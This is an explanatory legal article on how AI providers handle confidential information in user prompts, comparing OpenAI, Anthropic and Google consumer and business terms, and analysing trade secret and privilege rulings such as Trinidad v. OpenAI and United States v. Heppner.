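# Confidential information in AI prompts: when AI developers are liable and what a lawsuit can cost them

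## What happens to a confidential prompt, and who might complain?

A prompt is anything a user gives an AI system, including typed text, uploaded files and code that the system reads. People often give commercial AI systems information that somebody would rather keep private, such as a company's source code, a client's tax file or a patient's test results. The prompt goes to the provider, the company that develops the system and runs it for users. The best-known providers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The provider then holds information that may belong to someone it has never dealt with. Trade secret law, the law of confidence, privacy and consumer law, and contract law all affect what it may do with that information, and courts have only begun to apply these laws to AI.

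Suppose an engineer cannot find a bug in her employer's unreleased product. She pastes two hundred lines of source code, with the company's name and the word "confidential" at the top, into a chatbot through her personal account, and the chatbot finds the bug. Something similar happened at Samsung in 2023, when engineers uploaded proprietary code to ChatGPT to check it for errors. *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026), an article from the US law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that Samsung responded by banning employees from using the tool.

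### How often it happens

Many other employees have done what the engineer did. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), almost half of employees admitted to breaking their employer's rules on AI and to giving public AI tools sensitive work material, such as financial data or customer details. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). KPMG sells advice on managing AI, but a university team led the work. The figure depends on what people were willing to admit and does not show how often each person did it.

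Harmonic Security sells a browser extension that records what employees send to AI tools. It examined 1 million prompts and 20,000 files from workers at US and UK companies and found sensitive information in more than 4% of the prompts and nearly 22% of the files, according to SC Media's *Almost a quarter of the files workers upload to AI*. Harmonic earns more when employers worry about leaks, so it may define "sensitive" broadly. Still, its data suggest that the engineer's case is ordinary. Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025) reports that about 26% of the sensitive prompts went to the free version of ChatGPT and that code was the most common kind of sensitive material.

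Prompts contain personal information far more often than company secrets. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to label chat messages and found personal information in 34.5% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations. Much of it was mild, such as an age mentioned in a question about fitness, but 632 conversations contained direct clinical identifiers such as medical record numbers.

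### The path of the prompt

The first step, sending the code to the provider, happens on every account because the model runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI stores what it receives on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. Under its *US privacy policy*, updated on September 10, 2026, OpenAI also collects account details, the user's internet address and the type of device, so it can usually connect the code to a person. A coding agent, a program that opens and edits files on its own, might have sent the provider much more than two hundred lines.

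Her employer will probably see none of this. The administrators of a business account can open its users' chats, but not chats in personal accounts.

AI developers also store prompts by default. A ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's history until she deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. The company makes exceptions for security and legal reasons, and for de-identified data, which is user data stripped of names and other identifying details. Developers store temporary chats too, but for less time. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

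Software then checks the prompt for abuse. OpenAI's tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. They search for violations of the law or OpenAI's rules, not for other people's secrets, and ordinary source code would rarely set them off. Opting out of training does not end this kind of screening. Google says it still uses chats to protect its users and the public, with help from human reviewers, and Anthropic reserves the right to analyze conversations that its safety systems flag.

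Whether a person reads the code depends partly on the user's settings and partly on chance. When OpenAI's systems flag a conversation for possible abuse, trained staff assess it along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A reviewer might therefore see the code because of something else the engineer wrote. Reviewers also read chats to check quality. Google passes a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, including contractors, who judge the answers and suggest better ones. It keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her history. OpenAI allows staff and contractors to look at content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and improve its models. Users can opt out only of having their content used to improve the models.

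Providers take some care to hide who wrote a prompt. Google disconnects chats from the account before it sends them to contractors. According to *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic unlinks chats from the user's ID before any review and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Unlinking hides the engineer's identity but may not hide her employer's, because the company's name is in the first line of the file. That could matter in court, because a reviewer who reads the line may have what the law calls "reason to know" that the code is someone's secret. This means the reviewer is aware of facts from which a reasonable person would infer that someone disclosed it wrongly or by mistake.

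Training depends on the type of account more than any other step does. To train a model, a provider adjusts the model's internal numbers using very large amounts of text, which can include prompts. OpenAI may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company does not train on content from business accounts, or from the API developers use to build its models into their own software, unless the customer opts in. Anthropic and Google also have separate terms for business customers. The table covers personal accounts.

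| Provider | Does it train on personal chats? | What continues after the user says no |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | The opt-out covers new conversations only |
| Google | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | Google may still use chats that the user submits with feedback, and anonymized data that it makes from chats |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the account's setting allows it | Anthropic may still train safety models on flagged chats, and may use whole conversations that the user rates with a thumbs up or down |

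Anthropic says it trains on consumer chats if the user chooses to allow it. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same policy, which took effect in autumn 2025, as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the chats unless the user disables the setting. An engineer who has never opened the settings page should assume that Wheeler's description applies to her.

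If the code does enter training, a stranger might be able to get it back out, but the chance is probably small for this engineer because two hundred lines are a tiny part of any training set. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models identify general patterns and do not store text like a database. Anthropic has a stake in that description, which leaves open whether a model might sometimes repeat a passage from its training data. Troutman Pepper Locke treats it as a real possibility that a company's secrets could end up in someone else's output. The safeguards also do not fit her case well. OpenAI tries to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, but source code is mostly not personal information.

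A stored prompt can leak even if no model is trained on it. An intruder could break into the provider's systems, or the engineer could share a link to the conversation without thinking about what it contains. OpenAI tells users that no internet transmission is fully secure, and it may hand content to the authorities or other parties when the law requires it.

### The legal terms

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, such as limiting access and requiring staff to sign confidentiality agreements. Unreleased source code, formulas, pricing models and customer lists are good candidates. In this case the owner is the employer, not the engineer. In the United States, an owner can sue for misappropriation, the wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret, under the federal Defend Trade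 Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) or similar state laws.

A duty of confidence is an obligation not to reveal or misuse information received in trust. It can come from a signed agreement or from a relationship, such as that of doctor and patient or lawyer and client. English and Canadian courts can also impose it, even without a contract, on someone who received information in circumstances that made it clear the information was confidential. The duty covers more than trade secret law does, since a patient's diagnosis is confidential but has no commercial value.

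Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and it need not be secret. If the engineer's file included a test list of real customers with their addresses, the provider would hold those customers' personal data, and privacy law would apply even if no one considered the list valuable.

Breach of contract is simpler. It occurs when one party to an agreement fails to do what it promised. The engineer has two contracts, one with her employer and one with the provider. The employer stands to lose the most, but it normally has no contract with the provider covering her personal account, and so no promise to enforce. The engineer can enforce the provider's promises to her, but she may have lost very little.

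A company is liable when it has a legal duty to pay or to obey an order because it has broken the law or a contract. Its exposure is all the harm a dispute can do to it, whether or not it is liable, including legal fees, disclosure of internal documents, settlements and damage to its reputation. A provider may spend millions of dollars on a dispute even if it wins every ruling.

Liability always depends on what someone knew, promised and did, so nobody is liable merely because a secret passed through their system.

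### Four possible claimants

The user has the most direct relationship with the provider. The engineer would allege a broken promise, for instance that the company trained on her chats after she opted out or kept them after she deleted them. She might add that it misled her about privacy. The provider would point to its warnings. Google asks people not to enter confidential information "that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see", OpenAI makes a similar request about sensitive information, and Anthropic advises care with confidential business documents. A user would also have difficulty claiming that the chat contained her own trade secrets. In January 2026 a federal court in the Northern District of California dismissed such a claim in *Trinidad v. OpenAI*. The court held that the plaintiff, who had no lawyer and had developed her alleged secrets through ChatGPT, had voluntarily disclosed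 them to OpenAI, Troutman Pepper Locke reports.

The employer, which owns the information, could make the more serious claim that the provider misappropriated its trade secret or breached a duty of confidence by reading the code, training on it or letting it leak. The provider's warnings are a weaker defense here because the employer never agreed to them. But the employer has to show that the provider did something wrongful, and receiving code it didn't ask for is a weak basis for that. The employer also has to show that the code is still secret. In National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026), lawyers at Sheppard Mullin argue that merely entering a trade secret into a public AI tool may threaten its legal protection, even if the employee meant well.

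The engineer is easier to sue, since she owes her employer duties under her employment contract. In *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*, in federal court in Connecticut, a company sued a former salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with an AI transcription tool and kept access to the recordings after losing the job. If a lawyer pastes in a client's file, or a nurse pastes in a patient's results, the client or patient would be the one to complain, rather than an owner of the information. They would complain about breach of confidence and privacy, probably first against the professional they had trusted.

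A competitor or a customer could suffer harm much later. Suppose the chatbot gives a rival company part of the code, and the rival builds it into a product without knowing where it came from. If the engineer's employer finds out and sues, the rival may have to withdraw the product and could then sue the provider for supplying confidential code. Or suppose the leaked code reveals a security flaw that criminals use to rob the employer's customers, who allege that the provider was careless with the data it stored. Both claims depend on tracing the harm to a single paste, which would be very hard.

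A regulator can act without proving that the code was a trade secret or that anyone lost money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could allege that a provider deceived people about what it does with their chats. In the EU and the UK, a data protection authority could allege that the provider had no lawful basis for storing personal data or training on it, and any individual can trigger an inquiry by lodging a complaint.

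## What do AI providers promise about confidential prompts?

The engineer who pasted her employer's code into a chatbot accepted a contract when she opened her account. The provider's obligations to her depend mostly on the type of contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have consumer terms for free and personal accounts, and business terms for companies and for developers who use the API. All three promise confidentiality to business customers but not to consumers.

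### Consumer terms and business terms

A paid account can still fall under consumer terms. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when someone uses them to run its coding agent, Claude Code. Its commercial terms cover the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. The contract for Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, depends on how the developer signs in. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI*, Google may train on her code if she uses a personal Google account, but treats it as confidential if she connects through Google Cloud or the paid API.

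The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) with its *Business Terms*, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) with its *Commercial Terms of Service*, and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) with its business terms for Google Cloud and the paid Gemini API.

| Contract | In force since | Duty of confidentiality | Training by default | Who may read prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | January 1, 2026 | No | Yes | Staff and contractors, for purposes that include improving the models |
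| OpenAI, business | Undated | Yes | No | Staff and contractors who need to know and owe a duty of confidentiality |
| Anthropic, consumer | October 8, 2025 | No | Yes | Reviewers, for example when safety systems flag a chat |
| Anthropic, business | The day the customer accepts the terms or first uses the service | Yes | No | Employees, agents and advisers who need to know and owe a duty of confidentiality |
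| Google, consumer | July 30, 2026 | No | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Staff and contractors, who read a subset of chats |
| Google, business | Varies by product | Yes | No | The 2024 API terms provide for reviewers only on the unpaid version |

A company should check which business contract it has. OpenAI's undated text still refers to ChatGPT Team, an older plan name, and some customers may have OpenAI's newer Services Agreement instead. Google's business promises are spread over several documents. A Google Cloud clause, quoted by msamo in the Google forum question *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, requires Google to get a customer's "prior permission or instruction" before training on its data. A version of the Google Cloud terms for US government buyers also contains a confidentiality clause and lets customers keep their rights in their data.

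OpenAI and Anthropic also leave ownership of the prompt with the user or customer. OpenAI's consumer terms do so only "as between you and OpenAI", so they don't settle whether someone else owns the material. The engineer never owned the code, so she has no ownership to keep or transfer. Google's consumer terms add a license to copy and use what people upload, for purposes that include developing new technologies. The engineer cannot grant that license for her employer's code.

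In October 2025, trade secret scholar Camilla Hrdy noted in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* that ChatGPT's terms for ordinary users do not promise confidentiality, while OpenAI's enterprise terms require it of both sides. She thought the lack of a promise would make it very hard for an ordinary user to sue if OpenAI took the user's secret for itself. The consumer terms that took effect on January 1, 2026 still contain no duty to keep prompts secret, and they let OpenAI use prompts to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. OpenAI also declines to guarantee that content will be secure, and Anthropic disclaims any warranty of security or privacy.

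Business customers get something close to a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic agrees that everything a customer submits is the customer's confidential information, even if it isn't marked confidential. It may use the material only to carry out the contract, must protect it with at least reasonable care, and must destroy it on request, except for backups and any copies it must keep by law. OpenAI makes a similar promise but may still use the content to enforce its policies, including by checking for abuse. Both companies make the usual exceptions for information that becomes public and for disclosures required by law.

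Google gives its clearest warning to developers who use the Gemini API without paying. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) tells them: "Do not submit sensitive, confidential, or personal information". A later version keeps the warning. Google's generative AI terms from March 2023 were stricter and prohibited users from entering any personal or sensitive information. Under the 2024 terms, developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got the protections of the paid service even when they used the free one.

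### Opting out of training

People with personal accounts have to opt out to keep their prompts from being used for training. ChatGPT users turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies. Hrdy implied in 2025 that OpenAI's opt-out was hard to figure out. Gemini users turn off "Keep activity", and Claude users change the training choice in their account settings.

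Google's and OpenAI's opt-outs cover only future chats, so an engineer who pastes code on Monday and opts out on Tuesday has not withdrawn the code. At Anthropic, she can also delete the chat, and the company says in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it will not use deleted conversations for future model training. Deletion does not affect models that Anthropic has already trained on the chat.

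Users who have opted out can still share their chats by accident when they send feedback. If a Gemini user has turned off "Keep activity" but sends feedback about a poor answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files. Trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to improve its models. An engineer who complains about an answer in the afternoon could give Google code that she pasted into a different chat that morning.

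In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations*. Reading chats to improve the service is hard to call a breach of OpenAI's terms, because they allow the company to use chats for that purpose.

Newer features let reviewers see more. Gemini can operate Android apps for the user, taking screenshots as it works. Google says that trained reviewers look at these screenshots while "Keep activity" is on, and that the screenshots can include anything visible in the app. The user may therefore expose a client's message without typing it.

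### Clauses that move risk to the user

The first of these clauses is a warranty, a promise that a fact is true. ChatGPT users warrant that they have "all rights, licenses, and permissions needed" to provide their prompts. Anthropic's consumer terms contain much the same promise, as do the business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google asks people in its consumer terms to make sure that they have the necessary rights. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also include the warranty. The engineer breaks this promise when she pastes the code, because her employer never allowed it.

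If the employer sues, the provider can cite the warranty to argue that the engineer told it she had permission. This may not defeat the employer's claim, because the file was marked "confidential" and a reviewer may have read it.

An indemnity goes further, because it is a promise to cover someone else's losses when an outsider makes a claim. Every user makes this promise under Anthropic's consumer terms. If the employer sued Anthropic over the pasted code, Anthropic could ask the engineer to pay its damages and reasonable legal fees. She probably could not afford to, and California courts can refuse to enforce terms they find grossly unfair. Still, the clause gives Anthropic a reason to bring her into the dispute. OpenAI's and Google's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organizations.

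| Contract | Most the provider will pay | Indemnity over prompts | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | Businesses and organizations only | Arbitration, with no class actions |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | Every user | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google, consumer | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | Businesses and organizations only | Courts in Santa Clara County |
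| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees | Every customer | Arbitration, with no class actions |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Every customer | Arbitration, with no class actions |

In business contracts, the provider and the customer indemnify each other against different claims. The provider defends the customer if an outsider alleges that the AI system or its training data infringes intellectual property, and the customer defends the provider against claims about what the customer typed. Google Cloud's terms divide the risk similarly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

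If a consulting firm uploads a client's pricing model through a Claude Team account and the client sues Anthropic, the firm has to pay for Anthropic's defense and any judgment, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or violation of the law. If Anthropic secretly trained on the pricing model, for example, the firm would not have to pay for claims arising from that training. OpenAI's customer indemnity contains no such exception.

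The providers' terms cap how much they pay. An engineer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. An engineer with a free account could recover at most $200 from Google and $100 from OpenAI or Anthropic. All three also exclude liability for lost profits, which are usually the main loss when a trade secret leaks.

Companies with business accounts face the same problem on a larger scale. A customer that pays $60,000 a year might lose $5 million in sales because the provider leaked its product plans. OpenAI lets customers claim lost profits for a breach of confidentiality, but it would cap this customer's total claim at $60,000 unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Anthropic excludes lost profits even for a breach of confidentiality and sets the same cap, with no exception for gross negligence. The caps do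 not apply to indemnities, so a customer that must indemnify the provider over a prompt can owe far more than it could recover if the provider leaked one.

California law governs all three companies' US consumer terms. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (April 2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, though it can limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract. To recover more than the $100 limit, a user would therefore need to show that the provider deliberately violated a duty outside the contract, such as one under privacy law. Google's consumer terms exempt gross negligence and willful misconduct from its cap. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that some countries and states do not allow limits like theirs.

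A ChatGPT user who has a dispute with OpenAI must first try to settle it informally for 60 days. The case then goes to arbitration, where one private decision-maker, instead of a court, hears it by video if possible. The user gives up the right to a jury and cannot join a class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. US courts usually enforce such waivers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against many class-action waivers.

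A user can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of creating an account. Users can also take individual claims to small claims court, and either side can ask a court for an order to stop "intellectual property infringement or misappropriation". If 25 or more people with the same lawyers file similar claims, the arbitration service groups them into batches of up to 50, which reduces the fees compared with handling each case individually.

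### What a broken promise is worth

If the engineer opted out of training and OpenAI trained on her later chats anyway, she would have a good claim for breach of contract, because the terms give her the right to opt out. Anthropic's users could rely on even plainer wording, since the company may train on their chats "unless you opt out".

Promises made outside the terms of service may be harder to enforce. OpenAI tells users that its privacy policy "does not form part of these Terms". A user who complained that OpenAI had kept a deleted chat might therefore have to rely on privacy and consumer law instead of the contract. Google's users agree that its privacy policy applies to them, which gives them a better argument that the policy's promises are part of the contract. Google could answer that it accepts liability only for breaches of its terms and its service-specific additional terms, and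 that the privacy policy is neither.

The engineer would then have to prove a loss, and she may not have one. A freelance inventor who typed in her own unpublished design would have more to lose, but the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits would limit what she could recover. For most individuals, the useful remedy would be a court order requiring the provider to stop using the chats, perhaps with a small payment.

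Providers face a greater risk when many users sue together. OpenAI's class waiver makes this difficult. Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms contain no class waiver, so users could try to bring a class action in California. They would need to show that the breach harmed them, and a court would have to agree that their cases were similar enough to decide together. If the provider's liability were capped at $100 per user, a million users with valid claims could still recover up to $100 million in total.

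In two early cases, the provider's terms helped to defeat the user. One was *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a trade secret case decided in January 2026. According to IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection*, the plaintiff lost because she had shared the material when nothing obliged OpenAI to keep it secret, so the judge did not need to decide whether her acceptance of OpenAI's terms was an enforceable contract.

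In early 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan took a similar approach in the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*. After the defendant's indictment, his lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Rakoff rejected the claim, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' chats and disclose them to others, including regulators. Both rulings were against people who had used the service themselves, so neither decided what happens to an owner of confidential information who never used it.

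### When the terms bind an employer

The engineer's employer never accepted the consumer terms, and a contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). An employee had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer, but a federal agency could still sue the employer over his treatment because the agency had not agreed to arbitrate. By the same logic, the engineer's employer could take OpenAI to court, ask for a jury and claim far more than $100.

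The principle also means the employer ordinarily cannot enforce the provider's promises to the engineer. Google's consumer terms explicitly give no legal rights to other people or organizations.

A provider might argue that the engineer accepted the terms on her employer's behalf. Whether she did would depend on agency law, the rules about when one person can act for another. She could bind the company if it had authorized her to open such accounts, or if its own conduct had led the provider to reasonably believe that it had. The company could also become bound later if it learned about the account and chose to keep benefiting from it. An employer that pays for its staff's personal subscriptions is therefore in a weaker position than one like Samsung, which banned the tool.

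An employee without actual or apparent authority ordinarily cannot bind her employer, so IPWatchdog's warning that employees who accept consumer terms without authorization can unknowingly bind their organization to training on its data seems too strong as a statement of law. The providers' terms also support the employer. OpenAI requires anyone who uses its services for another entity to have the authority to accept the terms, and Google requires an authorized representative to agree for an organization. A provider that sets this condition would have little reason to assume that any employee with a personal account has met it. The warning is more convincing as practical advice, because the organization's data can end up in the training data whether or not the contract binds the organization.

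The employer's position is less clear if the engineer's account uses a work email address. OpenAI and Anthropic may move such an account into the organization's business account, usually after notifying the user. The administrator can then open the engineer's chats. If the company finds its source code there and does nothing for a year, it will have more trouble arguing that it never accepted the arrangement.

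Some employers will already have a business contract with the provider when an employee pastes code into a personal account. OpenAI could then argue that the employer must go to arbitration, because its business terms cover any claim relating to "this Agreement or our Services". The employer could answer that the contract defines "Services" as services for businesses and developers, which would exclude a personal ChatGPT account. Anthropic would have a weaker argument because its clause covers only disputes relating to the commercial terms. If the employer lost this argument, the provider's liability cap might also apply, which could reduce a claim worth millions to a year's subscription fees.

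## Is a secret still protected after it is typed into a chatbot?

If the engineer's employer sues the provider for misappropriation and no contract bars the claim, the employer must first show that the code is still a trade secret. If pasting the code into the chatbot ended its legal protection, there was no secret to misappropriate, and the claim fails however carelessly the provider behaved.

Under the DTSA, information can stop being a trade secret if it becomes generally known or "readily ascertainable", meaning easy to work out by legitimate means. It can also lose protection if its owner fails to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. Few people can see two hundred lines of code on a provider's servers, so a provider would usually argue that the owner failed to take reasonable measures.

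### Trinidad v. OpenAI

According to IPWatchdog, *Trinidad v. OpenAI* was the first decision to address this question directly. Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued it on January 5, 2026. Rebecca Trinidad, who represented herself, had sued OpenAI in July 2025. She alleged that while using ChatGPT she had invented ways of "cultivating emergent identity and sovereign agency" in AI systems, and that OpenAI had copied them and sold them as its own. She claimed that several products came from her work, including ChatGPT Agent and the Study Together feature, and that OpenAI had split her design for a companion device, the "Soul Shard", into three parts and sold them in partnership with other companies.

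OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, which asks a court to end a case because the complaint, even if true, shows no violation of law. Tigar therefore had to accept Trinidad's factual allegations, and he had to read them generously because she had no lawyer. Her trade secret claim still failed because she had not alleged any measure to keep her "protocols and frameworks" secret. She also said she had developed them in ChatGPT, so she must have given them to OpenAI.

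Tigar relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a US Supreme Court case about pesticides. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data to sell its products, and it objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court held that a trade secret is property, but that an owner who discloses it to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information" loses the property right. Monsanto's rights depended on what the government had promised when it received the data. Monsanto could claim compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, but not for data submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it then knew the agency might disclose the data or use it to assess competitors' products.

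By that reasoning, a provider's promises matter a great deal, and OpenAI's consumer terms contain no promise of confidentiality.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of ChatGPT's output. Tigar answered that she had to show the information was secret, not just that she owned it. An author owns the copyright in a published novel, for example, but the plot is not secret. Trinidad also argued that she had never validly consented to OpenAI's use of her ideas, because the terms were a take-it-or-leave-it contract too unfair to enforce. Tigar held that she had not taken reasonable measures to protect the information, whether or not the contract bound her, because she had accepted the terms and handed the information over.

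Trinidad's other claims failed too. She had not registered a copyright, and federal law overrode her unfair competition claim to the extent it rested on the copying of her ideas. Tigar dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot file the same claims again. He called it a "highly improbable notion" that she had greatly improved ChatGPT by using it and that OpenAI had then taken her innovations. He also noted that other courts had repeatedly dismissed her similar lawsuits against other AI companies as frivolous.

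The ruling is a weak precedent for a stronger case. No lawyer argued Trinidad's side, and she described her secrets so vaguely that it was hard to tell what they were. She also told the court that she had published some of her work online, which could have ended its secrecy regardless of her use of ChatGPT. Tigar considered only the consumer terms, and he had no reason to consider a case in which the owner of the secret had never used ChatGPT. Other judges can consult his ruling but do not have to follow it, even in the same district.

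A good lawyer probably wouldn't change the result, though, for someone who types her own secret into a personal account. A freelance inventor with a precisely described design would still have given it to a company that never agreed to keep it confidential.

### United States v. Heppner

The second ruling that trade secret lawyers often cite concerns attorney-client privilege rather than trade secrets. The privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided whether it covered a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, an executive of GWG Holdings, of defrauding its investors out of more than $150 million. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports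 on his possible defense. FBI agents seized the reports at his home when they arrested him in November 2025.

Rakoff ruled against Heppner from the bench on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons a week later. Privilege covers a confidential communication between client and lawyer that the client makes to get legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat Heppner's claim of privilege. Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, even without a subpoena. He found it harder to decide whether Heppner had used Claude to get legal advice. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, but he had used it on his own initiative.

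The part of the ruling most relevant to trade secrets is a footnote. Heppner's lawyers said he had typed in privileged information that they had given him. Rakoff wrote that Heppner gave up the privilege by typing it into Claude, just as he would have by telling any other third party. If the same reasoning applied to trade secrets, a secret would lose its protection as soon as its owner typed it into a consumer chatbot. The Sheppard Mullin lawyers writing in National Law Review call the implications for trade secrets "direct".

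Privilege rulings such as *Heppner* are only indirect evidence about trade secrets. Judges interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence out of court, and a client usually loses it by telling any outsider. Trade secret owners routinely share secrets with suppliers and consultants, and they keep their protection as long as the recipients owe them a duty of confidentiality. *Heppner* therefore supports the view that consumer terms do not create that duty, but it does not show that using an AI system forfeits a secret in every case. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that Judge Rakoff left open, including whether the result would change with a non-public tool or another provider's privacy policy.

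Rakoff's reliance on Anthropic's right to train on chats is also open to question. He cited the February 2025 version of the company's policy, which predates its move from opt-in to opt-out training that autumn. Anthropic's right to disclose chats to others is a firmer basis for his conclusion.

Commentators disagree about the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. They read it to mean that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, arguing that a chatbot is more like someone the user talks to than a writing tool.

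The ruling may still be appealed. Heppner was awaiting sentencing for fraud on October 22, 2026, according to *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026). A defendant ordinarily cannot appeal before being sentenced, so an appeals court would normally not have reviewed Rakoff's reasoning by then.

### Rulings that protected AI chats

In civil cases, by contrast, judges have mostly protected a person's exchanges with an AI system. Four rulings from 2026 treated them as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. Two are federal rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan and *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two, the state court rulings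 in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* and *Assini v. Hayward*. In all four, the judge ruled on a dispute over evidence before any trial.

| Ruling | Court and date | Who used the AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner* | Federal court, Michigan, February 10 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | She kept her AI material private |
| *Morgan* | Federal court, Colorado, March 30 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work product rules covered his AI use, but he had to name any tool he had used on confidential files |
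| *Tate* | Texas Business Court, June 3 | A party with lawyers | The chats stayed private, except for pages that were not genuine work product |
| *Assini* | New York trial court, June 4 | A defendant without a lawyer | The judge cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for his whole account |

Lee and colleagues call *Heppner* the "lone outlier" but argue that the rulings are consistent, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without telling them. The cases also involve different kinds of protection. A party loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. In *Warner*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", so using one did not disclose the plaintiff's material to an opponent. He also rejected the defendants' request for her material because it came too late, so his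 view of ChatGPT was an alternative reason for the ruling.

Patti's reasoning is of little help to the owner of a trade secret, who can lose protection by telling anyone who owes no duty of confidentiality, even someone who is not a rival.

Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell's reasoning in *Morgan* is more useful to trade secret owners. She compared AI systems to Gmail, which also stores users' messages on a company's servers, and concluded that sending information through a third party does not forfeit all privacy. In her view, people can reasonably expect some confidentiality from a chatbot even if they know that a company stores what they type. The judge in *Assini* adopted the same view. An owner could add that businesses routinely keep confidential files in online storage without losing their rights.

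But Braswell did not trust ordinary chatbots with the other side's secrets. The defendant had handed over confidential documents, a category that could include trade secrets, and the plaintiff appeared to have put some into an AI system. She barred both sides from putting such documents into AI tools unless a contract prohibits the provider from training on them and from disclosing them to others, except where the service needs the disclosure to work. The provider must also delete the material on request, and the user must keep written proof of these protections. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and low-cost tools. Her order is the closest a judge has come to describing reasonable measures for AI, although she was managing evidence and not applying the DTSA.

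The Texas judge in *Tate* borrowed from her approach. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), he read the withheld chats in private before ruling. He also ordered the party to identify every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. Judges have not settled what happens when someone breaks an order like Braswell's, but Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* lists sanctions and loss of protection among the possible consequences.

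### Is telling one company the same as telling the world?

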